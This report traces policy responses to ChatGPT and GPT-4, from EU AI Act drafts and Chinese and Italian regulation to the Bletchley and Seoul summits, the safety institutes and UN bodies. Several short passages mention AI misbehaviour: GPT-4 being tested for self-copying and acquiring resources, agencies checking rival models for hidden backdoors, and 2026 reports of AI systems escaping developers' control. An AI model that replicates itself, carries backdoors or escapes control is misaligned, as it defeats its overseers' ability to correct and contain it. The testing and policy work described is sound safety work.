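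The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after what Gstrein and colleagues call an unprecedented 36-hour marathon. They lowered the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the Spanish draft. The draft had also required every developer to evaluate its models with state-of-the-art methods, but the deal limited this duty to models with systemic risk. Some doubt remained until ambassadors approved the final text on 2 February 2024, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*.

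The key phrases changed as follows.

| Text | Time from ChatGPT's launch | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | 19 months before | Duties follow a system's "intended purpose" |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | 12 months before | Release alone does not make a general-purpose system "subject to the provisions of this Regulation" |
| French draft, May 2022 | 6 months before | Systems with possible high-risk uses "shall comply with the requirements" listed |
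| Council position, December 2022 | Agreed 12 days before, adopted 6 days after | An implementing act "would specify how they should be applied" |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | 6 months after | Rules for a model "trained on broad data at scale" |
| Final deal, December 2023 | 12 months after | Extra duties for a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" |

### Mazzini and Uuk on what ChatGPT did to the Act

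Gabriele Mazzini, the proposal's main drafter at the Commission, thinks that ChatGPT's timing damaged the law. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a Silicon Continent essay highly critical of EU regulation, draws on an interview he gave to the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September 2025. In his account, the sudden appearance of general-purpose AI created "enormous time pressure" and fuelled "apocalyptic scenarios". Everyone was keen to pass a law before the terms of the Commission and Parliament ended in 2024. The essay argues that legislators added a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished text when they could have started a careful separate process.

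Uuk thinks the legislative process worked. The gap was known from 2021, and ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". On this reading, the institutions adapted the law while they still could and left the details to a code of practice that they can revise without reopening the Act.

The two men agree that the first proposal handled general-purpose AI badly and that ChatGPT made the issue urgent. They disagree about how good the result is, and the drafts partly support each view.

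Uuk is right that the Council had agreed on duties for general-purpose systems before ChatGPT's launch, so the common story that the EU had no answer to it is wrong. But the Council's approach was weak because the duties still depended on high-risk uses, and a developer could avoid them by excluding those uses in its instructions. OpenAI could probably have tried this in its terms and conditions, though the requirement that exclusions be made in good faith might have stopped it.

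Mazzini's best evidence is the text in which the Council promised a consultation and a detailed impact assessment before any requirement took effect. After ChatGPT, legislators wrote duties for models directly into the law without an impact assessment of those duties. They also changed the computing threshold by a factor of ten in the final ten days, which suggests they did not deliberate over it for long.

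His argument about time is weaker. The deadline came from the June 2024 European elections, which would have taken place anyway, and Parliament voted later than it had planned. The slower process he wanted partly happened after the law passed. Uuk reports that nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting the code of practice, which appeared in July 2025. Silicon Continent concedes that some of the provisions it dislikes most, such as the high-risk categories for education, predate the rush to regulate general-purpose AI.

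The four checks from the Sputnik comparison give different results for different parts of the Act. The Council's rules on general-purpose AI came before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT did not cause the EU to regulate it. But rules for the models themselves, with a special category for the most capable, appear only in texts written after the launch. They address what ChatGPT had made visible, a single model with millions of users and no particular purpose. In its press release on the June vote, Parliament named ChatGPT as an example of what it wanted to cover. The final law names no product, but a recital gives large generative models as a typical example of general-purpose AI.

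It is hard to credit ChatGPT alone, because other releases and events also came before Parliament settled its text. Google announced Bard in February 2023, and GPT-4 and the pause letter followed in March. The language about large training runs probably came more from GPT-4 and the letter than from ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on an older model. If none of these events had happened, the Act would very likely have contained something close to the Council's version, which gave some developers duties but left the details for later and offered an easy way to avoid them.

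### China's rules for generative AI

China is a useful comparison because OpenAI never offered ChatGPT there, and Chinese regulators had acted earlier than the EU. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on "deep synthesis" in January 2022. With two ministries, it issued the final rules on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's launch, and they took effect in January 2023. The rules are best known for regulating deepfakes, but they also cover services that imitate a person in conversation or writing. Providers must verify users' identities and clearly label content that could mislead the public.

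China therefore had binding rules for chatbots before most people had tried one. Its regulator still published separate draft measures for generative AI on 11 April 2023. ChatGPT influenced this draft indirectly, through the Chinese companies that had hurried to produce their own versions. Baidu had presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, four weeks earlier, and Alibaba presented its model on the day the draft was published.

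The draft covered matters that the deep-synthesis rules had barely touched, especially training data and responsibility for a model's answers. Some of its demands were nearly impossible to meet, since no developer can guarantee that a language model's answers will always be true. The final Interim Measures, published in July and effective from 15 August, softened most of these points.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
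|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI in services for the public in mainland China | Excludes organisations that do not offer such a service to the public there |
| Accuracy | Content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
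| Forbidden answers | Providers retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers correct the model and report the problem, with no fixed period for retraining |
| Security assessment | Every service for the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan for some violations | Penalties under existing laws |

Both versions require content to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid material that undermines state power. They differ mainly in how much developers must promise about the technology and how freely companies and laboratories can build models for internal use.

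Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, attributes the softening largely to objections from Chinese academics and companies, at a time when the economy was weak and officials worried about falling behind the United States. The change in issuing bodies supports this explanation. The internet regulator published the draft alone, but seven bodies signed the final text. They included the science and industry ministries and the state planning commission, which all have reasons to want a strong AI sector. The final text also added provisions encouraging innovation and the sharing of computing power. But the agencies do not publish their deliberations, so outsiders have to infer their motives from the changes and from public debate at the time.

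The wave of chatbots that followed ChatGPT very probably caused China to write the 2023 measures. It also gave officials a reason to weaken them, because the chatbots seemed to be both a threat to information control and an industry that China had to keep.

### Italy uses a law from 2016

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted faster than any legislature because it already had a law to apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, covers companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU and process their personal data.

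On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) lists the regulator's reasons as the data breach, a doubtful legal basis for using personal data in training, poor information for users and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked access from Italy. On 11 April the authority agreed to suspend the order if the company made certain changes, and ChatGPT was available again by 28 April, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026).

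Other countries' data protection authorities had the same powers. OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so no single authority was in charge and each could investigate separately. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, set up a ChatGPT task force on 13 April 2023 to coordinate their work. The task force's May 2024 report gave only preliminary views, including that warning users about possible errors is helpful but does not satisfy the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

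The Garante continued its own investigation and announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024, the first under the GDPR for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, so neither order stands, and Digital Policy Alert's timeline shows no later step. According to PPC Land, the court ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a main establishment in one member state deals mainly with that state's authority. OpenAI had incorporated an Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian order of March 2023, and the Irish authority recognised it as the company's European establishment in February 2024. The court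 held that the case should have moved to the Irish authority then, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision.

ChatGPT's release clearly caused the Garante's investigation, although the data breach was the immediate trigger. The release did not change the text of the GDPR at the time. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments that would instead help AI developers by giving them more legal certainty about training on public data. PPC Land attributes the proposal partly to years of inconsistent enforcement.

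### The OECD and the Council of Europe

The OECD revised its AI texts twice after ChatGPT's launch. In November 2023 its members agreed on a new definition of an AI system. The 2019 definition covered systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for "human-defined objectives". The new one adds "content" to the list of outputs and covers systems that infer how to produce those outputs, for objectives that may be "explicit or implicit".

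Most of these changes had appeared in EU drafts before ChatGPT's launch, although they look like a description of it. Only the word "implicit" was really new. The Commission's 2021 proposal already listed content among the outputs of AI, the Slovenian draft used the verb "infer", and the Council's text of November 2022 had dropped the requirement that humans define the objectives.

The AI Act also helps explain the timing of the OECD's revision. GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers, reported that Parliament had changed its definition in June 2023 to match the OECD's. That gave OECD members a strong reason to update the OECD definition before the EU fixed the wording in law. ChatGPT probably did more to speed up this revision than to shape its content.

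The OECD had planned from the start to report on its AI Principles within five years, and ministers adopted the revised version in May 2024, exactly five years after the original. ChatGPT's release affected the text but not the pace. In the new version, the OECD says more about misinformation and asks for ways to override, repair or safely shut down systems that cause undue harm. It said it was responding to the emergence of general-purpose and generative AI in particular.

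The Council of Europe adopted its convention in the same month, on 17 May 2024. Its negotiating committee had a mandate to finish by November 2023, so the publicity around ChatGPT did not lead to an early treaty. Much of the argument was about how far the obligations should extend to private companies, a dispute that did not depend on any particular model.

The convention has no separate rules for general-purpose models, and it takes its definition of an AI system almost word for word from the OECD's revision. The most likely trace of generative AI is in the article on transparency, which asks states to consider how people can identify AI-generated content. That idea predated ChatGPT, since the Commission's 2021 proposal already required disclosure of deepfakes. On this evidence, ChatGPT did not speed up the convention and had at most a small effect on its wording.

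## Why did ChatGPT and GPT-4 lead to summits and safety institutes?

Officials in Brussels, Beijing and Rome dealt with ChatGPT mainly through existing laws and drafts. Britain and the United States had no comparable bill in progress, and Japan, which chaired the G7 in 2023, had a year of ministerial meetings to plan. Between March and November 2023, these three governments led most of the new international activity: a code of conduct for developers, an American executive order, the first global summit on AI safety, and the first two AI safety institutes, which are state bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

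OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. The company reported that GPT-4 scored in around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in around the bottom 10 percent. A later re-analysis put GPT-4's result considerably lower, but in the spring of 2023 the comparison made it seem that AI could improve this much in under four months, partly because the two releases were so close together. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT.

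OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, training data and computing power secret, citing competition and safety. Before the release, it chose some fifty outside experts and the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, to test the model. The centre tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found that the versions it tried could not do so effectively.

| Date in 2023 | Who acted | Proposal or action | What it produced |
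|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI | Released GPT-4 | A new yardstick for "the most powerful model" |
| 22 March | Future of Life Institute | A six-month pause in training anything more powerful | No pause, but months of debate |
| 24 April | UK government | £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models | The UK AI Safety Institute, in November |
| 4 May | White House | Meeting with four company heads | Voluntary commitments, in July |
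| 20 May | G7 leaders | Talks on generative AI, to finish within the year | A code of conduct, in October |
| 30 May | Center for AI Safety | One-sentence statement on extinction | A text that ministers quoted |
| 7 June | Rishi Sunak, UK prime minister | A global summit on AI safety | Bletchley Park, in November |
| 21 July | White House and seven companies | Eight voluntary commitments | Material for the G7 code |
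| 30 October | President Joe Biden | Executive Order 14110 | Reporting duties for very large training runs |
| 30 October | G7 | International code of conduct | A voluntary baseline for developers |
| 1–2 November | 28 countries and the EU | Bletchley Declaration | More summits and a scientific report |

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release, though the press reported it only a week later. It called for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. By 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023). The count later passed 31,000.

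The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" was plainly a response to GPT-4. It called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and it cited OpenAI's technical report on the model and an early study by Microsoft researchers to support its claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". It also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and argued that this point had come.

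No developer paused and no government imposed a moratorium, even though the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a narrower pause than many headlines suggested. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that other research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

The letter's recommendations to governments fared better. It called for dedicated AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic content, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Within eight months, watermarking was part of both the American commitments and the G7 code, American developers had to report their largest training runs, and Britain was paying for safety research. The resemblance shows that officials had a ready list of measures when they went looking for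 one, but not that the letter persuaded anybody, because most of these ideas had circulated among AI policy researchers for years.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that described the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Politicians could use this statement much more easily than the pause letter because it made no demands of companies or governments, and the people making the technology were among those giving the warning.

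### Washington: a meeting, a set of promises and an order

On 4 May, Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House. Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". The government announced $140 million for new AI research institutes the same day, and several developers agreed to let hackers attack their models in public at a conference in August.

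Negotiations followed, and on 21 July Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments. They promised to have people inside and outside their companies test new models before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, which exempted GPT-4, named in the text as an example of the existing frontier.

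Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October, went further. Much of it dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs, which the White House had already covered in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights before ChatGPT's launch. The new part, on frontier models, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. Spain's draft for the EU AI Act used the same figure four weeks later.

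Two of Biden's aides told the Associated Press what had moved him to act on AI. Jeff Zients, his chief of staff, recalled Biden's instruction to move at least as fast as the technology. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, bad AI poetry, and voice cloning that needs only a few seconds of speech. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, which, according to Reed, gave him more to worry about. Of these examples, only the poetry is likely to have come from a chatbot. Aides tell such stories partly for effect, but by this account Biden was reacting to generative AI in general rather than GPT-4 in particular.

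### The G7 and the Hiroshima process

ChatGPT's release put generative AI on the agenda of G7 meetings that would have taken place anyway. Japan had chosen Hiroshima as the site of the 2023 leaders' summit half a year before the launch, in May 2022, and a meeting of digital ministers was a normal part of the programme. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in Tokyo on 10 April 2023. At the end of that month the digital ministers agreed to take up generative AI, and on 20 May the leaders asked for a "Hiroshima AI process" in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. The process had to finish by the end of the year, when Japan's presidency also ended.

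On 30 October, the G7 issued eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Much of what did not come from the OECD Principles resembles the commitments that seven American companies had agreed with the White House in July: outside testing, protection of weights, watermarking and public reports on what a model can and cannot do. They are similar because the White House had consulted about twenty governments on the commitments and announced that it wanted the commitments to support Japan's process. In effect, the G7 adopted them, with some additions, as its common position.

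### How Britain came to host a summit

Britain changed course more than the other two. On 29 March, the day the pause letter reached the newspapers, the government published a white paper proposing that existing regulators apply five general principles in their own fields, with no new AI law or regulator.

The taskforce also began with a different purpose. The government announced it on 13 March in a review of defence and foreign policy. GPT-4 was released a day later, so it cannot have been the reason, though ChatGPT could have been. In April the taskforce, modelled on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, received £100 million. Its purpose was then largely industrial, which was to build up Britain's own capability in foundation models and use them safely in public services.

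By June the government's emphasis had shifted toward safety. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". After the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on AI risk, he said publicly that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. A week later, on a visit to Washington, he announced the summit. The taskforce then got a new chairman, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who had argued in the *Financial Times* in April for slowing the race to what he called "God-like AI". In September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, which focused mainly on safety research.

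The clearest official account of what persuaded Sunak is his speech of 26 October. He read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on AI risk as the view of hundreds of leading experts, though he added that people need not lose sleep over the risk. He also said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because governments did not yet understand the models well enough to write sensible laws. That reasoning supports creating an institute to test models more than it supports passing a law.

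### What Bletchley created

About 150 people met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Governments issued the declaration on the first day, while discussions were still going on (UK government, 2023). Diplomats had thus settled the text in advance, and the summit gave them a deadline.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists China, the United States, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia among the participating countries. The countries agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again in 2024. Getting both the United States and China to sign was a diplomatic success, two weeks after Washington had tightened its controls on selling AI chips to China. It was possible because the declaration required little of either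 country. Each would develop its own policies, "collaborating as appropriate", and the text says twice that approaches may differ because of national circumstances and legal frameworks.

The second day's agreement was more substantive but had fewer parties. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), "a number of countries" and the leading developers accepted state-led testing of the next generation of models before their release. The government parties were the United States, Britain, the EU and a group of their allies, but not China. Companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and governments agreed to build the capacity for it, each "depending on their circumstances", but the agreement set no deadline or penalties.

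Two new bodies were to do this work. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which kept the taskforce's chairman and stayed within the science and technology department. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a US counterpart within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. Neither government needed a new law to set up its institute. Britain's started with a wide remit, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to loss of control over AI.

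The third product was a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned Bengio to lead it, with a writing group of academics and an advisory panel with members from the participating countries. It was fairly obviously modeled on the UN's climate panel, although governments do not approve Bengio's text line by line. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records that he had signed the pause letter in March. By autumn he was working for the British government, which opposed a pause.

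ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led officials to expect another such release, and the reasons ministers gave for acting concerned future models more than existing ones. Neither the declaration nor *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, the technology minister's statement to Parliament (Scully, 2023), names ChatGPT, GPT-4 or any other model. The chair's summary refers to "considerably more powerful models" that companies would release in 2024, and to a narrow window for action before then.

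### What Seoul added

South Korea and Britain held the follow-up summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Bengio's team published an interim version of its report a few days earlier, as input for the meeting.

The main novelty was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted, including developers from the United States, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and Canada, and one from China, Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. The framework would define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it would not develop or release the model. This was stricter than anything in the 2023 commitments, but the companies would set the thresholds themselves and judge whether they had crossed them.

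Ten countries and the EU also agreed to form a network of safety institutes so that they could share methods and eventually accept each other's results. Those without an institute agreed to found one. Some founding members mostly renamed existing organisations. Singapore, for example, gave the new title to a digital trust centre that had opened in 2022.

China had joined the common position at Bletchley. It sent representatives to the next summit too, but joined neither the leaders' declaration nor the longer ministerial statement, which 27 countries and the EU adopted.

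### Why new bodies and soft law, and not a treaty?

Presidents and prime ministers who wanted results in 2023 turned to summits and safety institutes partly because they could set them up quickly on their own authority. A prime minister can announce a unit inside a ministry and staff it within months. By contrast, the Council of Europe was still negotiating its AI convention when the Bletchley summit met. An American treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, which had not passed even an ordinary law on frontier AI.

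A second obstacle was that in 2023 nobody had an accepted test for whether a model was dangerous. States can verify a missile treaty by counting missiles, but a binding limit on AI could have referred only to the amount of computation, which is at best a rough proxy for danger. The institutes and the report can therefore be seen as preparation for rules, and the participants at Bletchley seem to have viewed them that way. They discussed whether voluntary commitments would need "a legal or regulatory footing in due course", whether developers should have to prove some models safe before deploying them, and whether governments should begin testing early in a training run. They then put these ideas off until the summits in South Korea and France.

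The Seoul commitments included a weaker version of the second idea, in which companies promised to apply their own thresholds but had no duty to prove safety. By the time governments could measure models somewhat better, several had lost interest in binding rules, so the preparation was used for other purposes.

The main states also had reasons to avoid a treaty. The United States had nearly all the leading developers and little reason to give other countries a vote on them. China was very unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to its laboratories while Washington was restricting its supply of chips. Britain wanted to attract AI companies and had just told them that it would not legislate. A declaration gave all three most of the political benefit of a treaty while committing them to almost nothing. Supporters of non-binding agreements can argue that the alternative in 2023 was no agreement.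 That seems right for China, but it is less convincing for the G7 countries, which had similar legal systems and the power to regulate the companies, and still chose a voluntary code.

### How much of this did the releases cause?

The timing and content of the policy response both suggest that the releases helped prompt it. No government had announced a global summit on AI safety before ChatGPT, and Britain decided to hold one within three months of GPT-4's release. The 2019 generation of AI principles had no category for the most capable general-purpose models, whereas the July commitments, the executive order and the Bletchley Declaration are all built around such a category. The best before-and-after comparison is the British taskforce, which was announced the day before GPT-4 and shifted its purpose from industry to safety within about three months.

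GPT-4 alone cannot explain that move, because every government saw the same model. France and Germany spent the autumn trying to protect their own developers from EU rules. Sunak had particular reasons to act. Britain had left the EU and had no part in the AI Act, and it was also outside the council in which American and EU officials were discussing a voluntary AI code that May. A summit offered Britain a role between the US and the EU, and Sunak said in June that he wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation. Scully told Parliament a week after Bletchley that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". The summit probably would not have happened in 2023 under a prime minister with no interest in technology.

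Even without the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the G7 would have met in Hiroshima and its ministers would have said something about AI. Japan's G7 presidency explains why there was a process with a December deadline. That process concerned generative AI because of the releases.

Research groups and campaigners already had proposals. Jess Whittlestone, an AI policy researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had argued in 2021 that governments should build their own capacity to measure AI systems, which is close to what a safety institute does. The Global Partnership on AI had begun as a plan for an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. As Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict, people with finished proposals used the opportunity that the releases created.

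The releases very probably explain why the response came in 2023 and why it focused on frontier models. They explain much less about who acted or what form the response took. Without them, Britain would still have had some kind of AI taskforce and the G7 would still have produced a paragraph on AI, but the summit, the two institutes and the scientific report would probably not have existed that year. The effects of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are hard to separate. ChatGPT had made voters and ministers pay attention, and GPT-4 gave people who feared much stronger models a reason to be heard. Their warnings also set the summit's priorities, which annoyed critics who thought present harms mattered more.

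### What became of the American institute

The American measures were the easiest to undo. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained about regulation "under the guise of national security". In October 2026 the centre was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the whole federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, although some experts find it more aspirational than accurate.

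The mandate changed along with the name, but it still includes testing. NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which are close to the concerns of 2023. Its new tasks are to assess rival countries' models for hidden backdoors, secure American "dominance" of international standards, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The body grew out of an international summit, but its job now includes resisting some of what other participants might want to do. One of the models it has assessed, GLM-5.2, comes from Z.ai, the renamed Chinese company that joined the Seoul commitments.

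The centre now has more partners but is less independent. In 2026 it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, citing the news site The Information. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, adds that officials there have had to report informally to a White House office.

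The same report describes a weak organisation. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It has stopped publishing its assessments of how safely particular models perform, although NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. Some observers think that closeness to the President could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics fear that the White House will soften its findings to suit the industry.

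In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact, returning to the approach the White House took in July 2023.

### What became of the other bodies

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew, and in February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* lists its priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, which removed the social part of its 2023 remit. The institute continued its work on dangerous capabilities, and it still describes testing leading systems before their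 release as part of its job.

The UK's AI Security Institute has survived two changes of prime minister and the breakup of its parent department in 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million in October. It still has no power to compel companies to do anything. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow, because its access to models depends on good relations with the developers.

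The international products of 2023 and 2024 have all survived in some form.

| Body or text | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct | Still voluntary; since 2025 the OECD has collected companies' reports on how they follow it |
| Seoul company commitments | Most large American developers had published a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 |
| Network of safety institutes | Since December 2025 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator |
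| International AI Safety Report | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026; the United States withheld its support from the second |
| Summit series | Paris in 2025, New Delhi in 2026, Geneva planned for 2027 |

The network's membership has changed along with its name. Canada and South Korea opened institutes in November 2024, France followed in January 2025, and Australia announced one in November 2025 with almost A$30 million over four years. The EU takes part through its AI Office, which, unlike nearly all the others, has legal powers over developers. The British institute, the American institute and the network have all dropped "safety" from their names, but governments have closed none of the three, which fits Peters and Hogwood's figures on American agencies.

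The British institute has also begun to address the Prime Minister in public. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November 2026, and Downing Street published it the next day. Henry de Zoete had advised Sunak on AI in the year of the Bletchley summit. Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, a report in the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten*, calls the letter ominous and describes Burnham as shaken by it, although his government has been more lenient on AI than the rest of Europe.

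## How did the United Nations respond, and what did it build?

Most governments had no part in the G7 code of conduct, and Britain chose the subject and guests of the Bletchley summit. The United Nations (UN) was the obvious place for the governments left out to demand a say, since each of its 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Between 2023 and 2026, the UN created a temporary group of advisers, then a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI governance. None of these bodies can test a model or make rules for companies.

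### Plans from before ChatGPT

In July 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a panel on digital cooperation under Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. He responded to the panel's report with the *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, which the United Nations (2020) released two and a half years before ChatGPT. In it he said he planned to create an advisory body on AI, made up of member states, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups.

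Guterres wanted this body because developing countries were largely missing from the prominent forums on AI. He also counted more than 160 sets of AI principles worldwide, with no common platform to connect them, and thought public authorities needed more expertise to oversee the technology. Language models were not among his reasons. According to the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* page, he issued the roadmap on 11 June 2020, coincidentally the same day OpenAI announced its interface to GPT-3.

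More than three years then passed before the UN set up the advisory body. In 2021 Guterres also proposed a Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital technology that would cover AI among other subjects, such as internet access and data protection. States would adopt it at a "Summit of the Future". In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's launch, the General Assembly scheduled the summit for September 2024.

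### ChatGPT reaches the Security Council

By May 2023 Guterres was writing about AI with more alarm. In the United Nations policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), he complained that it was harder to bring a soft toy to market than an AI chatbot, and that existing laws and procedures were "too slow to respond" to innovation. He revived the advisory body and proposed an annual forum on digital cooperation. He also asked states to consider two ideas that were not in the 2020 Roadmap: a minimum share of AI investment for governance and alignment, and a fund for research on existential risks from AI.

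On 18 July 2023 the Security Council, the UN's 15-member body for peace and security, held its first formal meeting on AI. Britain, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened the meeting, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, used it to promote the autumn summit. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, said that generative AI had "shocked and impressed" him, and repeated the well-known estimate of ChatGPT's early growth. He welcomed calls for a new UN body and named three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research. He said he would convene his advisers as a first step.

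The United Nations' official record, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, shows that other speakers wanted different things. Jack Clark of Anthropic told the Council that governments could not leave AI to private companies and should themselves learn to test the systems. A minister from the United Arab Emirates saw a "brief window of opportunity" for common rules, a phrase very close to Kingdon's term. China asked for developing countries to have equal access to AI products and services. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister told the Council that only humans had written his speech. The Council adopted no resolution that day. It took up AI again at other meetings, including one in September 2026.

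### The High-level Advisory Body

Guterres launched his High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened. At the press conference, he pointed to the past year's advances in chatbots, voice cloning and image generators, and described watching himself give a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak (*Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*). He had picked 39 members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations. The members served as individuals and spoke only for themselves, whereas the 2020 plan would have given seats to member states.

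The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report represented a majority view, so members did not have to agree with every point. Its best-known finding, as reported by the IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, is that seven states took part in all seven of the prominent AI initiatives it examined, while 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

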